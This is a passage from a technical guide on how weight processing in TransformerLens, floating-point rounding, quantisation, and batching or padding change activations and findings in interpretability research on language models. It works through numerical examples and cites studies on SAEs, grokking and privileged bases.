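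Folding the scale is still exact under RMSNorm because the algebra for $w$ doesn't involve the mean, and RMSNorm has no offset to fold. For RMSNorm models, TransformerLens tells users of its folding function to switch off offset folding and centring of the folded matrices. Centring the writing weights is also invalid because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, but the table of settings for the new model class lists that step as on by default and doesn't mention RMSNorm.

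Centring the unembedding normally preserves a model's predictions, but it can change them in models that cap their final logits, such as Gemma 2. Centring subtracts the same constant from every logit, and because the cap is nonlinear, this changes the differences between the capped logits. For example, Gemma 2's cap leaves logits of 20 and 25 about 3 apart, so the second token is roughly 20 times as likely as the first. If centring had first subtracted 20 from both, the capped logits would be 0 and 4.95, and the second token would be about 140 times as likely.

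The derivations also assume that a normalisation comes directly before every matrix that takes input from the residual stream. In post-norm models, the normalisation comes after the block's computation, so folding and centring would need a new derivation. TransformerLens classifies OLMo 2 and BERT-style models as post-norm.

### Moving a result from one convention to the other

For a LayerNorm model, the relation between the two streams is simple. Write $x_c$ for the centred vector. Then

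$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \lVert x_c \rVert^2 + n\bar{x}^2,$$

which in the example is 14 = 2 + 12. The cosine similarity between $x$ and $x_c$ equals the ratio of their lengths, so the larger the mean, the more the versions disagree. Comparisons between activations can change even more. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which a researcher might describe as similar. After centring they are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which point in opposite directions.

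Plots of the stream's length depend on the convention for the same reason. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that the length of the residual stream grew exponentially with depth on dozens of prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so centring would lower every point on such a plot. It would leave the growth rate unchanged only if the mean grew at the same rate as the rest of the vector. The post also cites earlier work that found growing norms in the weights that write to the stream and stable norms in the query, key and MLP input weights. Folding multiplies those input weights by the learned scales, so that comparison also has to use either folded or unfolded weights throughout.

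A linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, can give different answers on raw and centred activations. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) and a threshold of 2 scores the raw vector (3, 1, 2) at 4 and the centred one at 0, so its answer changes. In general, centring changes the score by the vector's mean $\bar{x}$ times the sum of the probe's weights. A probe trained on centred activations from initial weights of zero gives raw and centred activations exactly the same scores, because every update adds a multiple of a centred vector and the weights therefore always sum to zero. A probe trained on raw activations may also use information from the mean, which later layers of a LayerNorm model cannot use because they subtract it. Its accuracy would then overstate how much information is available to those layers.

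Steering vectors transfer better than one would expect from the cosine of 0.38. Adding the same vector to the raw and the centred stream leaves the two streams differing only in their means, so the steered models still make identical predictions. The steering strength transfers less reliably, because researchers often scale a steering vector to length 1 before choosing $\alpha$. If they scale (3, 1, 2), only a part of length 0.38 has any effect after the next LayerNorm, whereas all of the scaled (1, −1, 0) does. A strength of 10 with the first vector is therefore equivalent to 3.8 with the second. If a paper reports $\alpha$ without stating whether the vector was centred before scaling, the effective strength is uncertain by a factor of 2.6 in this example.

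Replacing the whole stream with its value from another run likewise gives the same result under both conventions, but zeroing a single head does not always do so. With the original weights, zeroing the head also removes the constant that comes from its value bias. After processing, that constant is in the block's output bias, so it remains. A head's measured importance can therefore differ between two models with identical predictions, only because the software stores the constant in a different place.

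### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE feature is active when the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction exceeds a threshold. For example, a feature might have the direction of (3, 1, 2), scaled to length 1, and a threshold of 2. The projection of the raw vector is 3.74, so the feature is active, but the projection of the centred vector is 0.53, so the feature is off. As with an SAE on the wrong layer, no error message appears. The reconstruction error would usually rise, but a researcher without the original figure for comparison could attribute the higher error to poor training.

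SAELens is the library for training and using SAEs that is most closely related to TransformerLens. Its *Usage Guide* says that most SAEs are trained on raw activations, and that the default processing in TransformerLens' older loading call "may break your SAE". It recommends a variant of the call, `from_pretrained_no_processing`. The guide doesn't quantify the damage, and the algebra suggests that it varies a lot between models. The guide's example is a residual-stream SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an RMSNorm model, where folding leaves the stream unchanged and centring should never happen. But for GPT-2, centring shifts the SAE's input at every token.

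SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* gives narrower advice to people who train SAEs, recommending only that they switch off the centring of the writing weights. The two pieces of advice agree for SAEs on the residual stream or on MLP outputs, because the other default steps don't change those activations. They can differ for SAEs on the outputs of attention heads before the output matrix, because folding the value biases shifts those activations by a constant. An SAE can learn to absorb this constant only if it is present during training.

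SAELens records the convention indirectly. An SAE's metadata includes the names of the model and hook point and the length of the training prompts, but none of these determines which form of the weights the SAE was trained on. That evidence is in the training configuration, a file called `cfg.json` that usually accompanies the SAE. Since SAELens 1.8.0, the configuration has had a setting called `model_from_pretrained_kwargs`, which holds the options that the trainer passes to TransformerLens. If the setting is empty, the reader still has to find out which defaults applied at the time. SAELens can also train on a Hugging Face model directly, and the hook point then has a Hugging Face name such as `transformer.h.1`, which implies raw weights.

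Some releases state the convention in words. The description of *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* identifies the training activations as the residual stream after each layer and gives the corresponding entry in the list of hidden states that the Transformers library returns. With this information, another researcher can obtain the same activations without TransformerLens. It would be a small addition to any SAE's metadata, and a rerun depends on it, among other things.

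### Logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Direct logit attribution does something similar for the output of a single component. Both must apply the learned scale of the final normalisation exactly once, and code written for one convention omits it or applies it twice under the other.

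Suppose $u$ is again (1.22, −1.22, 0), the learned scale is (2, 1, 1), and the unembedding columns are (1, 0, 0) for token A and (0, −1.5, 0) for token B. The correct logits are 2.45 for A and 1.84 for B, so A leads by 0.61. Analysis code that expects folded weights skips the scale, so on raw weights it gives 1.22 and 1.84, and B leads by 0.61. Code that applies the full final LayerNorm to a folded model uses the scale twice, which increases A's lead to 3.06.

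The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package that adds a learned correction for each layer to the logit lens, avoids the double scale by loading GPT-2 in TransformerLens with folding switched off because, according to a code comment, the lens already applies the final normalisation. However, the call leaves the other defaults on, so the lens receives a centred residual stream. If the corrections were learned from raw activations, they could turn the missing mean into a difference in other directions, which the final LayerNorm would not remove.

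Researchers can check the scale in direct logit attribution by summing the contributions of all components and any bias terms. The sum should equal the model's logit difference. In the example, the sum is −0.61 but the model's logit difference is +0.61. The check takes a few lines of code and works on whichever version of the model the researcher has loaded.

### The changed default in TransformerLens 3.0

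The older call, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folded the normalisation and centred the writing and unembedding weights by default. Its replacement, TransformerBridge, keeps the raw Hugging Face weights, so its logits and activations match Hugging Face's and differ from those of the old class. To get the old behaviour, a user has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model, and the settings for the individual steps have moved to that call.

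This makes it easy to migrate a notebook badly. If a researcher replaces the old loading call with the new one, the predictions still agree, but the analysis code now receives activations in another coordinate system. A researcher who had set the processing options by hand would probably notice, because the new call no longer has them. One who relied on the defaults might not, and may never have known that the library processed the weights. Direct logit attributions would then omit the learned scale, but an SAE that had always received the wrong activations might start to work properly.

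Whether an old notebook fails silently depends on whether the old hook point names still work, and TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about this. According to the migration guide, names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` keep working on the new class through aliases. According to the compatibility mode page, those aliases are registered only once the mode is on. If the compatibility mode page is right, an old notebook stops with an error at the first lookup. The researcher can then fix the error by switching on compatibility mode or by changing to the new names, but only compatibility mode restores the old numbers.

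The TransformerLens maintainers recommend compatibility mode for logit lens work, direct logit attribution and plots of residual-stream norms. They recommend raw weights for comparing logits or generated text with Hugging Face's. They also list the use of old hook names as a reason to turn the mode on, but the option `no_processing=True` provides the old names and leaves the weights raw.

One reason given for the advice on logits, that folding causes the mismatch with Hugging Face, is misleading. By the derivation, folding changes logits only through rounding. The shift comes from centring the unembedding. A researcher who wants folded weights for an attribution and logits that match the reference can turn off `center_unembed` and leave folding on.

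The new default affects SAELens users less for now. The library has a beta class built on TransformerBridge, but its developers still prefer the older class for models that both support, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The older class loads processed weights by default, and loading raw weights requires the special call.

### Whether either convention is the true one

The raw weights are arguably the real model, because they are what the developers trained and released. Their activations are also better to store, because subtracting the mean later will centre a raw residual stream, but recovering the mean from a centred one requires running the model again.

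The argument for processing is that the raw weights contain distinctions that don't affect what the model does. The network always multiplies the learned scale $w$ by the next matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the function unchanged. According to TransformerLens, "it never makes sense" to treat the two as separate objects. That is right for questions about what the trained network computes, but less clearly right for questions about training, because an optimiser updates the two separately.

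Centring has weaker support, even from its developers. In the TransformerLens notes, the developers doubt that removing the extra dimension is useful ("I'm not convinced it is"), but the later guidance recommends it because it gives residual norms a meaningful zero. The algebra favours the later guidance for LayerNorm models. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which is the length of the centred vector divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The centred length therefore determines how much a contribution of a given size counts at the next layer. Under RMSNorm, the raw length determines this instead.

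Neither convention removes all the arbitrariness. Reordering the entries of the residual stream, for example so that (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 2, 3), doesn't change the predictions if all the weights that touch it are reordered to match. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the attention scores unchanged, and a similar rescaling is possible between the value vectors and the output matrix. Reordering the neurons within each MLP and the heads within each layer changes what the remaining hook points return. Together, these changes produce a model that computes the same function as the original but differs from it at essentially every hook point. The optional refactoring step in TransformerLens picks one of infinitely many equivalent versions of the queries, keys and values, and the maintainers call this step experimental.

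A finding describes the model rather than a choice of coordinates if it still holds after such rewriting. The effect of replacing a whole block's output is unchanged, as is a given head's attention pattern, even if the head's index changes. The length of a query vector can change, and the cosine similarity between two residual vectors is preserved by reordering but not by centring. A paper can still report these last two quantities if it states the convention used and, for a LayerNorm model, whether the conclusion holds after subtracting the mean.

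## Rounding error and number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round most results to the nearest value the format can hold. A parity test has to allow for the small errors this causes. These errors grow in some parts of a network, because a tiny difference can decide whether a whole feature or MLP takes part in the computation.

### The gap between neighbouring numbers

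Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fixed number $p$ of significant bits. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring numbers are

$$2^{\,e-p+1}$$

apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two.

| Format | Significant bits | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 128 and 256 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
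| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000015 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.125 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 1 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can hold only whole numbers. The value 200.4 becomes 200 in bfloat16, 200.375 in float16 and about 200.399994 in float32. The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently, so float16 has finer steps but a smaller range. Activations much above 65,504 become infinity in float16, while bfloat16 has the same range as float32.

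Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, adding 0.4 to 200 gives 200, and so does adding 0.4 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 200 plus 0.8 rounds to 201. A change in batch size can change the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and so change the result for the same prompt. Similarly, if an entry of the residual stream is 200 in bfloat16, a layer that contributes 0.4 to that entry leaves it unchanged.

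### Noise floors

The TransformerLens maintainers list the differences they typically see between their wrapper and the Hugging Face model. In float32 with eager attention, the largest difference in one forward pass is usually below 0.00005, which is half the parity test's tolerance. With PyTorch's faster built-in attention code, float32 differences can approach 0.0005. In bfloat16 with eager attention, the floor for these differences is 0.01.

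These floors come from one codebase, and the bfloat16 floor in particular may not transfer to others. Between 16 and 32, where many logits fall, neighbouring float32 values are 0.0000019 apart, so a difference of 0.00005 is about 26 steps. Neighbouring bfloat16 values in that range are 0.125 apart, so two bfloat16 logits of that size either agree exactly or differ by more than 12 times the floor of 0.01. They can meet the floor only if both programs round to the same value, which is plausible for a wrapper that runs the same operations in the same order. A rewritten model that adds the same numbers in another order could exceed 0.01 without having a bug.

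### The float64 test

A difference of 0.00008 in a float32 parity test could come from rounding error or a small bug, and its size alone is not enough to tell which. The maintainers recommend running both models again in float64. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding error, but if it stays the same size, there is a bug.

The number eight follows from the formats. Each operation returns the exact result times $1+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the relative rounding error of that step and is at most $2^{-p}$ in size. When the errors are small, the error in the output is approximately

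$$\sum_i s_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $s_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a relative change at step $i$. The $s_i$ depend on the model and the input, and they stay the same when the format changes. The limit on each $\delta_i$ falls from $2^{-24}$ in float32 to $2^{-53}$ in float64, a factor of $2^{29}$, or about 540 million. The total should therefore shrink by between eight and nine orders of magnitude, and a difference of 0.00008 should become roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

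Switching from float32 to float64 shrinks rounding error, but not the error from a wrong formula or constant. For example, the effect of using the wrong RMSNorm epsilon can be mistaken for rounding error in float32. The output shifts by the same amount in float64, where the shift is billions of times larger than the rounding error.

The test can make rounding noise look like a bug if one of the programs converts a value to float32 partway through, because errors of float32 size remain. It can also make a bug look like noise if the bug exists only in a low-precision format, as with the rounded token positions in Hugging Face's Gemma code, because the bug disappears in float64. The derivation also assumes that the output responds smoothly to small errors, which is false wherever the code compares numbers and picks some of them.

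### Thresholds and selections

Some SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$. The encoder computes a pre-activation $z$ for the feature, and the feature's activation is

$$a = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature with a pre-activation $z$ of 5.01 and a threshold of 5.00 is active in float32, with an activation $a$ of 5.01. In bfloat16, values between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart, so $z$ rounds to 5.00. This does not exceed the threshold, so the feature switches off, and a rounding error of 0.01 in $z$ causes an error of 5.01 in $a$. In float16, $z$ rounds to about 5.012 and the feature stays active.

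Rounding can also switch a feature on. If the threshold stays in float32 at 5.02 while the pre-activation is in bfloat16, a pre-activation of 5.018 rounds up to 5.03125 and exceeds the threshold. Running the SAE in float32 helps, but if the language model ran in bfloat16, the errors in the SAE's input remain. If the residual stream's entries are between 1 and 2, their rounding errors are independent, and the encoder direction has length 1, the last rounding of the stream alone typically moves the pre-activation by about 0.002.

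Other SAEs keep the $k$ features with the largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. Bfloat16 has only 128 distinct values between 4 and 8, so features often tie. Pre-activations of 5.00 and 5.01, for example, both round to 5.00. If only one of the two features can be kept, the sorting code's tie-breaking rule determines which.

Only features close to the threshold can flip, so the average reconstruction error may barely change. The risk is greater for a claim about one weak feature on one prompt. A researcher can check such a claim by comparing the feature's distance from its threshold with the noise in its pre-activation.

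The gate of a mixture-of-experts model makes a similar selection when it chooses which experts (MLPs) process a token. Scores of 1.302 and 1.305 both become 1.3047 in bfloat16, so rounding can change the choice. The TransformerLens maintainers attribute Mixtral's logit errors to this effect and report a standard deviation of 0.002. That statistic describes such errors poorly, because it would be the same if one logit in a hundred were off by 0.02 and the rest were exact. The largest error and the share of tokens for which the two versions chose different experts would be more informative.

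### Float32 and the grokking experiments

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and, much later in training, abruptly starts to answer unseen examples correctly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) studied this in a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The training code converted the logits to a higher precision before applying log-softmax, the function that turns logits into the log-probabilities used in the loss. When Nanda removed the conversion and changed nothing else, the loss curve developed large spikes.

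With two possible answers, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the correct logit's lead over the other. For $\Delta = 16$, the second term is 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, and float32 rounds the sum to 1 plus 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the next number after 1. For $\Delta = 17$, the second term is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the gap, so the sum rounds to 1 and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the correct logit is then also zero. In Nanda's explanation, such an example effectively drops out of training, so the network's answer to it can change. Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, then prolongs the disturbance enough to cause a spike in the loss.

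In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced the spikes in a one-layer model by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Many of their one-layer models grokked without any spikes, so grokking doesn't require them when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper's main finding, that the network adds numbers using sines and cosines, doesn't depend on the spikes. However, one supporting result involves losses small enough for float32 to distort. Replacing the logits with the researchers' inferred formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. At this scale, float32 would give each example a loss of zero or a multiple of about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so a comparison in that format would largely reflect how many losses had rounded to zero.

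Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking or Glitching?* that rounding triggers the spikes seen in networks trained without weight decay. When they kept the model's parameters in float32 and computed only the loss in float64, the spikes disappeared. Other researchers had previously named the spikes the slingshot mechanism and attributed them to the optimiser's dynamics.

They also explain how an error as small as 4 × 10⁻⁸ can matter. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the possible answers sum to zero. Once the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero, the others leave a small remainder that keeps pushing the average of the classifier's weights in one direction. This average and the average of the features that feed the classifier then reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually, the correct answer's lead shrinks enough on some examples that its gradient no longer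 rounds to zero. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which has been tiny, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch. The derivation assumes an idealised geometry late in training, but the float64 experiment doesn't depend on that assumption.

Rounding may affect grokking as well as the spikes. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their one-layer model without regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces cases of memorisation without grokking to the same rounding in the softmax. With higher precision, or a softmax designed to avoid the error, models grokked without regularisation in settings where they previously had not. Liu and colleagues, however, report that in modular division each spike coincided with a step up in test accuracy. Rounding therefore seems to stall generalisation in some runs and accompany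 progress in others. Anyone who claims that grokking requires weight decay should state the precision used to calculate the loss.

### A case where precision was not the cause

Trained transformers have a few residual stream coordinates with extreme values, although no coordinate should be special if the normalisation treats all directions alike. In that case, rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to every matrix that reads or writes it, should leave the model's function unchanged. Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that rounding was responsible for the extreme values. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

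Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether rounding error explains the extreme values that appear in some coordinates of the residual stream. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. The extreme values remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that gives the same result in any rotated coordinate system. They then applied random rotations to the trained model. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model would give the same outputs as the original, so any change in its loss must come from rounding. The baseline loss was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by much less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

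That experiment covers only the forward pass, so the researchers also trained a model that rotated its activations whenever a block read from or wrote to the stream, using one fixed rotation for all blocks. They measured extreme values with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised entries, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few entries are extreme. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream but similar to the baseline's inside the blocks, in the coordinates where attention and the MLP operate. This counts against the rounding hypothesis, which attributes the extreme values to rounding during additions in the stream, where they had disappeared. The model performed as well as the baseline.

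Elhage and colleagues describe their case as strong but "not completely airtight". They suspect Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates of the weights as special. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this suspicion with a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories. The special coordinates did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

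### Precision in SAE training

Low precision is attractive for training SAEs with many features because they need a lot of memory. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of number formats on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Both language models ran in bfloat16 throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of rounding in the SAE's own arithmetic, not in its inputs.

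The main comparison used SAEs with 32,768 features and 500 million training tokens. Storing the SAE's weights in bfloat16 did almost no harm. Low precision caused problems in the optimiser state, the running averages that Adam keeps for every weight. Each SAE had to reconstruct activations on start-of-sequence tokens, which were absent from its training data and have unusually large activations. On Gemma, SAEs with optimiser state of 16 bits or more had between 0.98 and 1.22 times the error of the full-precision SAE. The error was 23 times larger with 8-bit integer state and 66 times larger with 8-bit floating-point state. Stochastic rounding reduced the 8-bit integer figure from 23 to 2.1. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small updates are preserved on average instead of always being rounded away.

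A standard probing benchmark with 113 classification tasks did not detect the problem. With 8-bit integer state, the score on Gemma fell by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 difference between full-precision runs with different seeds. Activations at the start of a sequence are rare, so they hardly affect an average over ordinary text. The 23-fold figure applies to inputs that the SAE never saw in training, and it varies by model (5.6-fold on Qwen). The problem matters most to someone who applies the SAE to every token, including the first.

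Low precision also changed the number of active features in SAEs with learned thresholds. With the same settings, the SAE had 17 active features per token in full precision and 70 with 8-bit optimiser state. The training loss did not reveal this change. Measurements by chanind-goodfire showed that threshold updates were about 13 times smaller with 8-bit state, because rounding removed most of each update. Keeping only the thresholds' optimiser state in full precision largely fixed the problem, although this was tested with only one seed and a shorter run. Someone comparing two such SAEs could mistake the difference in sparsity for a difference between models or layers.

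A program may also use a different number format from the one in its configuration file. In Goodfire's first attempt, all eleven combinations ran out of memory at the same SAE size. A few small quantities had stayed in float32 for safety, and whenever one of them was combined with the largest array in the computation, the software converted the whole array to float32. Fixing this cut peak memory at that size from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB. Printing the format of the arrays during a run would reveal such conversions.

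### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the simplest scheme, each group of weights shares a step size $s = \max|W|/(2^{b-1}-1)$, where $b$ is the number of bits, and each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of $s$. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the step is about 0.0055 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4 bits. A weight of 0.04 then becomes 0.039 with 8 bits and zero with 4 bits. Unlike noise in the forward pass, quantisation changes the model itself, so a finding about the original model may not hold for the quantised version that people run.

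Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how quantisation affects SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Duan ran the original and quantised versions of each model on the same tokens, applied the same SAE to both, and computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions. A feature counted as surviving if its correlation exceeded 0.9. Duan also measured perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices.

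| Bits per weight | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Comparing the unquantised Pythia model with itself gave a correlation of 1.0000 and 100% survival, so the measuring code does not create changes on its own. This control is useful for any study of precision. Features with low peak activations were the most fragile. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in Gemma's lowest quarter by peak activation survived, against 92% in the highest quarter, as expected if small errors matter most for features close to their thresholds.

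Duan's main result is that 7-bit Gemma had better perplexity than the original although 18.7% of its features had degraded. The improvement recurred across token samples and under a second evaluation method. But the original Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main evaluation, while Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller, had about 68. The two models use different tokens and Gemma had shorter contexts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the larger model would be expected to have lower perplexity, and a gap this large suggests a problem with the Gemma baseline. If the original was working badly, it is less surprising that rounding improved it. The Pythia results aren't subject to this doubt, and they show perplexity worsening as features degraded.

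The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. For 6-bit Pythia, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Duan simulated simple rounding, not the more careful quantisation methods common in deployment, and did not test whether a degraded feature still works for steering. On these two models, 8-bit weights changed few features, but at 6 bits a researcher would need to repeat the measurement on the quantised model before applying a result from the original.

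## How batching, padding and attention code change activations

Researchers generally run prompts in a batch, an array with one row per prompt, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many rows almost as fast as one. The prompts usually have different lengths, so the software fills the short rows with padding tokens and passes a mask that marks the real ones. With exact arithmetic and correct code, neither step would change the activations at the real tokens. In practice, these activations often change for three reasons. GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different array shapes, attention implementations organise the same sum in different ways, and some code handles the padding wrongly. A different order of addition only produces rounding noise, which researchers can measure and allow for, but a padding error is a bug that changes what the model computes.

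### Batch size and the order of addition

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that the order in which a GPU's cores finish does not affect the results of a language model's forward pass. A common explanation for unstable results is that this order is unpredictable and changes the results of sums. The company multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. It also found that a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on the cores' timing. A common attention routine does use such operations in the backward pass, which computes gradients.

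Multiplying a row by a matrix can give a different result when the number of rows in the batch changes. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The test exaggerates the problem, because its running totals reach about a billion before large terms cancel and leave answers below 1.7 million. Errors in an ordinary model are much smaller but arise in the same way.

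Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. With a large batch, each core can take its own rows and compute each sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the routine that runs on the GPU) may divide each sum among several cores and combine their subtotals. Grouping the terms differently changes the rounding. A small batch can also lead the library to use a different hardware instruction, which adds the terms in its own order. The same applies to the sum of squares inside RMSNorm.

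The kernel that runs therefore determines the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this with a 2026 emulator that recomputes the activations of Qwen3-4B. For a whole MLP block, the emulator's values matched those of four types of GPU bit for bit. They also matched in all 71 million values compared for an attention block on a 4,000-token text. If a logit difference drifts when someone reruns a notebook, a changed batch size, GPU or library version is a more likely cause than random timing.

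### Attention code

Scaled dot-product attention (SDPA), PyTorch's faster alternative to eager attention, passes the work to one of several backends. The flash and memory-efficient backends are optimised, while the "math" backend follows the formula directly. All of them compute the same function as eager attention but group the additions differently, which is why TransformerLens' float32 noise floor is about ten times higher with SDPA than with eager attention.

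Activations can also depend on how the text is split across passes through the model. During generation, the model processes the prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then adds one token at a time, reusing stored keys and values. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are stored and 48 are new, a kernel that processes the two groups separately needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs four. Researchers often collect activations in a later pass over the finished text, so the activation at a token can differ from the one computed during generation.

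In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured this difference to check whether companies run the models they advertise. They generated text token by token in bfloat16, passed the finished text through the model once, and compared the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activations. With the same attention code in both runs, the maximum difference between the two lists was 7 to 25 entries, depending on the code. With different attention code, it was 8 to 25, so changing the code added little to the difference caused by processing the text in one pass instead of token by token. One unusual prompt may have set each maximum. When both runs used float32, the lists never differed by more than one entry.

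Small entries were much less stable than large ones. For the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 texts from Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of the 128 largest entries had the same power of two in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries. About 16,000 of the 8.2 million entries differed in size by at least 100 powers of two, which Ong and colleagues attribute to cancellation that left an exact zero in one of the runs. A claim about one small coordinate of the residual stream is therefore riskier than a claim about a large one.

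### Padding errors

Padding requires correct position numbers, a correct mask, and analysis code that ignores the padding. Each of these can fail without an error message.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. When software pads a 5-token prompt on the left to match a 12-token prompt in the same batch, the short prompt's real tokens should keep positions 0 to 4. If the code counts from the left edge of the array, they get positions 7 to 11, so the model adds the wrong position vectors and every later activation changes. The same mistake is nearly harmless in models with rotary embeddings, such as Llama, because shifting every token by seven places leaves the distances between them unchanged.

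Without a padding mask, real tokens can attend to padding on their left. They can also attend to padding on their right in a model such as BERT, where tokens attend in both directions, but not in a model such as GPT-2, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A mask can also hide real tokens by mistake. Many models have no padding token of their own, so people reuse the end-of-text token. Code that builds the mask by searching for this token will also hide a real one, such as the one that some tools place at the start of GPT-2 prompts.

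Even if the model handles padding correctly, the analysis code may not. When the padding is on the right, code that takes the last position of each padded row gets the activation of a padding token. The vector has the expected length, so the error is easy to miss. Averaging over all positions also includes the padding. In a batch with the 5-token and 12-token prompts, 7 of the 24 positions are padding, so padding gets 29% of the weight in the average. A steering vector or a mean ablation built on that average would have the same error.

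### Telling noise from a padding error

The test is to run one prompt alone, then in batches that differ from that run in as few ways as possible.

| Second run | What has changed | Result if the code is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt alone again | nothing | identical values |
| Several copies of the prompt | batch size | rounding noise |
| The prompt with others of equal length | batch size and neighbouring rows | rounding noise |
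| The prompt with a longer one | batch size, row length, padding, mask | rounding noise, perhaps somewhat larger |
| The prompt with the longer one, in float64 with eager attention | the same, but with less rounding | almost no difference from the prompt alone in the same setting |

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, since the choice of experts for one token can depend on the other rows in the batch.

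Two posts on the Hugging Face forum show why the comparison needs batches both with and without padding. In *Why do the value of logits change*, nnethercott ran DistilBERT on sentences of 7 and 12 tokens, separately and as a batch. When the batch was padded to 13 columns, neither sentence matched its separate run. With 12 columns, only the longer sentence matched. Since it matched despite the change in batch size, padding or row length was responsible for the mismatches. The mismatches don't establish a bug, because the check only reported true or false, and PyTorch's default tolerance is strict enough to reject ordinary float32 noise. Another user compared Llama 3 8B's logits for a single prompt with those for batches of two and three copies of it, which need no padding. The logits changed in bfloat16 but not in float32, as one would expect from rounding noise.

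Padding also makes the rows longer, and in PyTorch the mask can switch the computation to a different attention backend. A somewhat larger difference than in the equal-length test is therefore weak evidence of a bug. The float64 test for rounding error, in the last row of the table, is more decisive. Adding more padding also helps detect a position error in GPT-2, because the error changes with every extra padding token.

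EleutherAI's Bergson, a library that traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, automates part of this procedure. Bergson needs a separate gradient for each example, and some models give inconsistent gradients when it processes several examples together. Its diagnostic picks two random documents and computes the gradient for the shorter one twice, first alone and then in a batch with the longer one, which adds padding. It reports the cosine similarity of the two gradients over several trials. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes a later version that also tests batches whose examples have equal length. This version tries stricter settings in turn and reports which ones the model needs.

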